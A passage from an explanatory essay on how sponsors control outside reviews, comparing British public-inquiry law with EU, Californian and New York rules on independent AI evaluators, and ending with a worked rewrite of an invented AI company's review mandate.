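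Before the Act passed, the Canadian judge Peter Cory warned that it would let a minister obstruct an inquiry at every step. Cory had recommended an inquiry into the murder of the Belfast solicitor Pat Finucane, and he said he would advise Canadian judges not to serve on one held under the Act. The Justice Gap argues that ministers don't seem to need this much control, since the chairs are so senior and experienced.

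In March 2014 a House of Lords committee proposed stronger limits. Ministers would need the chair's consent, rather than just having to consult the chair, to set or change the terms of reference or to add or dismiss a panel member, as Local Government Lawyer summarises. The government refused. The Ministry of Justice's *Government Response to the Report of the House of Lords Select Committee* (2014) argued that ministers and chairs had worked well together. It also said ministers must keep the power to restrict evidence because they understood national security and international relations better than a chair could. The government accepted most of the committee's other recommendations.

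Ten years later a second Lords committee found that successive governments had failed to carry out the 2014 recommendations, and called this "inexcusable", according to 5 Essex Chambers' *What’s on the horizon for the conduct of Public Inquiries?* (2024). The committee asked for a weaker version of the consent rule: ministers could set the terms alone but would need the chair's agreement to change them once an inquiry had begun. It also asked that ministers publish the terms in draft, and proposed a new parliamentary committee to monitor whether governments acted on inquiries' findings.

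The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee report* (2025) rejected both the consent rule and the publication of draft terms. It argued that ministers should have the final say and that two published versions of the terms could cause confusion. It pointed out that ministers already announce an inquiry's broad scope before they settle the details, and agreed that victims and survivors should have a part in the process.

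The Cabinet Office also wrote that ministers and chairs "invariably" discuss and agree the terms. If so, a consent rule would restrict ministers very little. The best argument for keeping the power is that an unelected chair could otherwise block a sensible amendment when circumstances change. But a chair who knows that the minister can change the terms or end the inquiry may avoid a confrontation, even if no minister ever threatens to do either. As with a sponsor's right to approve a report, counting how often ministers use the power will not reveal this effect.

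To control delays, the 2024 committee recommended that chairs ask the minister's permission to run past an indicative deadline. That could save money, but it would reduce the inquiry's independence by letting a minister under investigation decide whether it gets more time. The government agreed only that indicative deadlines may sometimes be appropriate and may need revising.

Under the Act, a minister can end an inquiry early, so an inquiry whose likely conclusion would damage the minister formally fails the opposite-finding test. In practice, the minister would have to explain the decision to Parliament, which is harder when many people are waiting for the result, so the Act protects well-known inquiries better than obscure ones.

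### What AI laws and standards require

AI companies have fewer duties towards outside reviewers than British ministers have towards inquiries. The most detailed rules are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can sign its safety chapter to help show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models.

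Besides doing their own testing, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. Signatories choose the evaluators themselves and explain the choice to the Commission's AI Office. The code calls for giving evaluators adequate access and time, with 20 business days as an example of what most evaluations need. A signatory can go without independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

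Under the code, companies should also give the AI Office any available reports from these evaluators, and the evaluators keep control of publishing their findings. This control is close to the right that METR lacked until October 2026. However, the clause leaves existing confidentiality agreements in force, so a company may be able to regain its veto through the contract.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to disclose their use of outside evaluators, but a company that used none can comply by saying so. Developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law's rule on redactions is stronger. A company may remove material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but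 it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

As amended, New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows California's approach. An earlier California bill would have made developers hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

| | Who chooses the evaluator | Access and time | Publication |
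|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | The company, with reasons | "Adequate", with 20 business days as an example | Evaluators keep control, subject to confidentiality agreements |
| California's SB 53 | The company, if it wants one | No minimum | The company reports how far evaluators were involved |

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the information a company has provided is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. The company then chooses neither the question nor the reviewer. But the Commission becomes the sponsor, so the same concerns apply to its choice of experts and its control over publication.

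Several groups have proposed standards for the reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader who knew the level could judge how far to trust a favourable report. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations that includes METR, has published minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of firms that certify companies' AI management systems, but the company being certified normally still chooses and pays its certifier.

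Under all of these standards, a company can still pick the most lenient qualified firm. A regulator could instead assign reviewers from an approved list, but it would need enough qualified firms, and those firms might still be reluctant to upset companies that could buy their other services.

### What independence costs

Full independence can leave reviewers with too little information. The public learns about a flaw only if the reviewers find it and someone then publishes it. Suppose a reviewer working closely with a company has a 90% chance of finding a flaw and, after finding it, a 50% chance of being allowed to publish it. The public then has a 45% chance of learning about it (90% × 50%). If an outsider can publish anything but has only a 40% chance of finding the flaw, the public's chance is slightly lower, at 40%.

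A contract that raised the first reviewer's chance of publishing to 90% would raise the overall chance that the flaw is found and published to 81%. But if the company then restricted access so that the reviewer had only a 50% chance of finding the flaw, the overall chance would fall back to 45%. Rules on release therefore need to be combined with rules on access.

Independent inquiries can also be slow and expensive. British inquiries cost the public more than £130 million in 2023/24, and statutory inquiries that finished in the five years before the government's 2025 response took nearly five years on average. The Defense Science Board wanted red teams to have "independence with accountability", so that their work would be relevant and timely. It also warned that a heavy-handed red team brought in too early may condemn a promising but undeveloped idea.

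Requiring balanced membership can cause two problems. If members from opposing sides must agree on every sentence, they may settle on inoffensive but unhelpful wording, as happened to the red lines in the EU's ethics guidelines. The requirement can also give a weak position more space than the evidence justifies. Minority reports reduce the first problem, but only good judgment about who is qualified can deal with the second.

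### A mandate rewritten

Corvane is an invented AI company that wants an outside review of its safety policy. Its lawyers draft a one-page mandate that looks reasonable but gives Corvane all four controls. The table shows each clause, a better version and the control that the change limits.

| Corvane's draft | Rewritten clause | Control limited |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that the safety policy is robust and suggest improvements. | Assess whether the policy, as Corvane applies it, keeps the risk of catastrophic harm low. The panel may answer yes, no or not shown. | Question |
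| Consider the written policy for released models only. | Include models that Corvane uses internally. After answering the main question, the panel may add a subject if it publishes its reasons. | Question |
| Report only confirmed deficiencies. | Estimate the probability of each main danger and state how strong the evidence is. | Question |
| Corvane will appoint three respected experts. | Corvane appoints one member and a consumer organisation appoints another. Those two choose the chair from a list drawn up by a university that Corvane does not fund. Nobody on the panel may hold a financial interest in Corvane. | Membership |
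| Corvane will provide relevant documents and arrange interviews. | The panel may request any document and interview any employee in private. Corvane answers within five working days, and the panel publishes a list of refused requests. | Conduct |
| The panel will report within three weeks. | The panel has ten weeks and may extend the review once, by up to four weeks. | Conduct |
| Corvane will pay half the fee when it accepts the report. | Corvane deposits the whole fee with a third party before work starts. Payment does not depend on the findings. | Conduct |
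| Corvane will approve the final text. | Corvane has ten days to correct facts and comment. The panel decides what to change and publishes the comments. | Release |
| Corvane may remove confidential information. | Corvane may remove only customer data, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. The panel marks each cut, gives the reason and may say whether it agrees. Corvane may not remove the overall verdict. | Release |
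| Corvane may publish the findings. | Corvane announces the review and its due date before work starts. The panel publishes the report itself, with any minority report. | Release |

The change to the first clause matters most, because "confirm" assumes the answer. The third clause sets the burden of proof, and under the draft, a panel that was 60% sure of a dangerous gap in Corvane's security might have to leave that finding out.

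The payment clause is about conduct, but it also affects release. If Corvane can withhold half the fee until it likes the report, it can influence the wording without using its right of approval.

Corvane could still get round the new mandate. It might cancel the contract when the interviews start to go badly, so the contract should let the panel announce the cancellation and publish its findings so far, subject to the same redaction rules. The company could also accept a critical report and do nothing. If its directors promised to answer every recommendation in writing within 60 days, they would not have to act, but their answers would show which advice they had rejected and why.

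A company might refuse several of these clauses. If the reviewers can get only two, they should insist on the right to publish their overall verdict and the right to publish a list of what the company excluded or refused to show them. Readers could then give less weight to a favourable verdict if the evidence had gaps, and the company could not suppress an unfavourable one.
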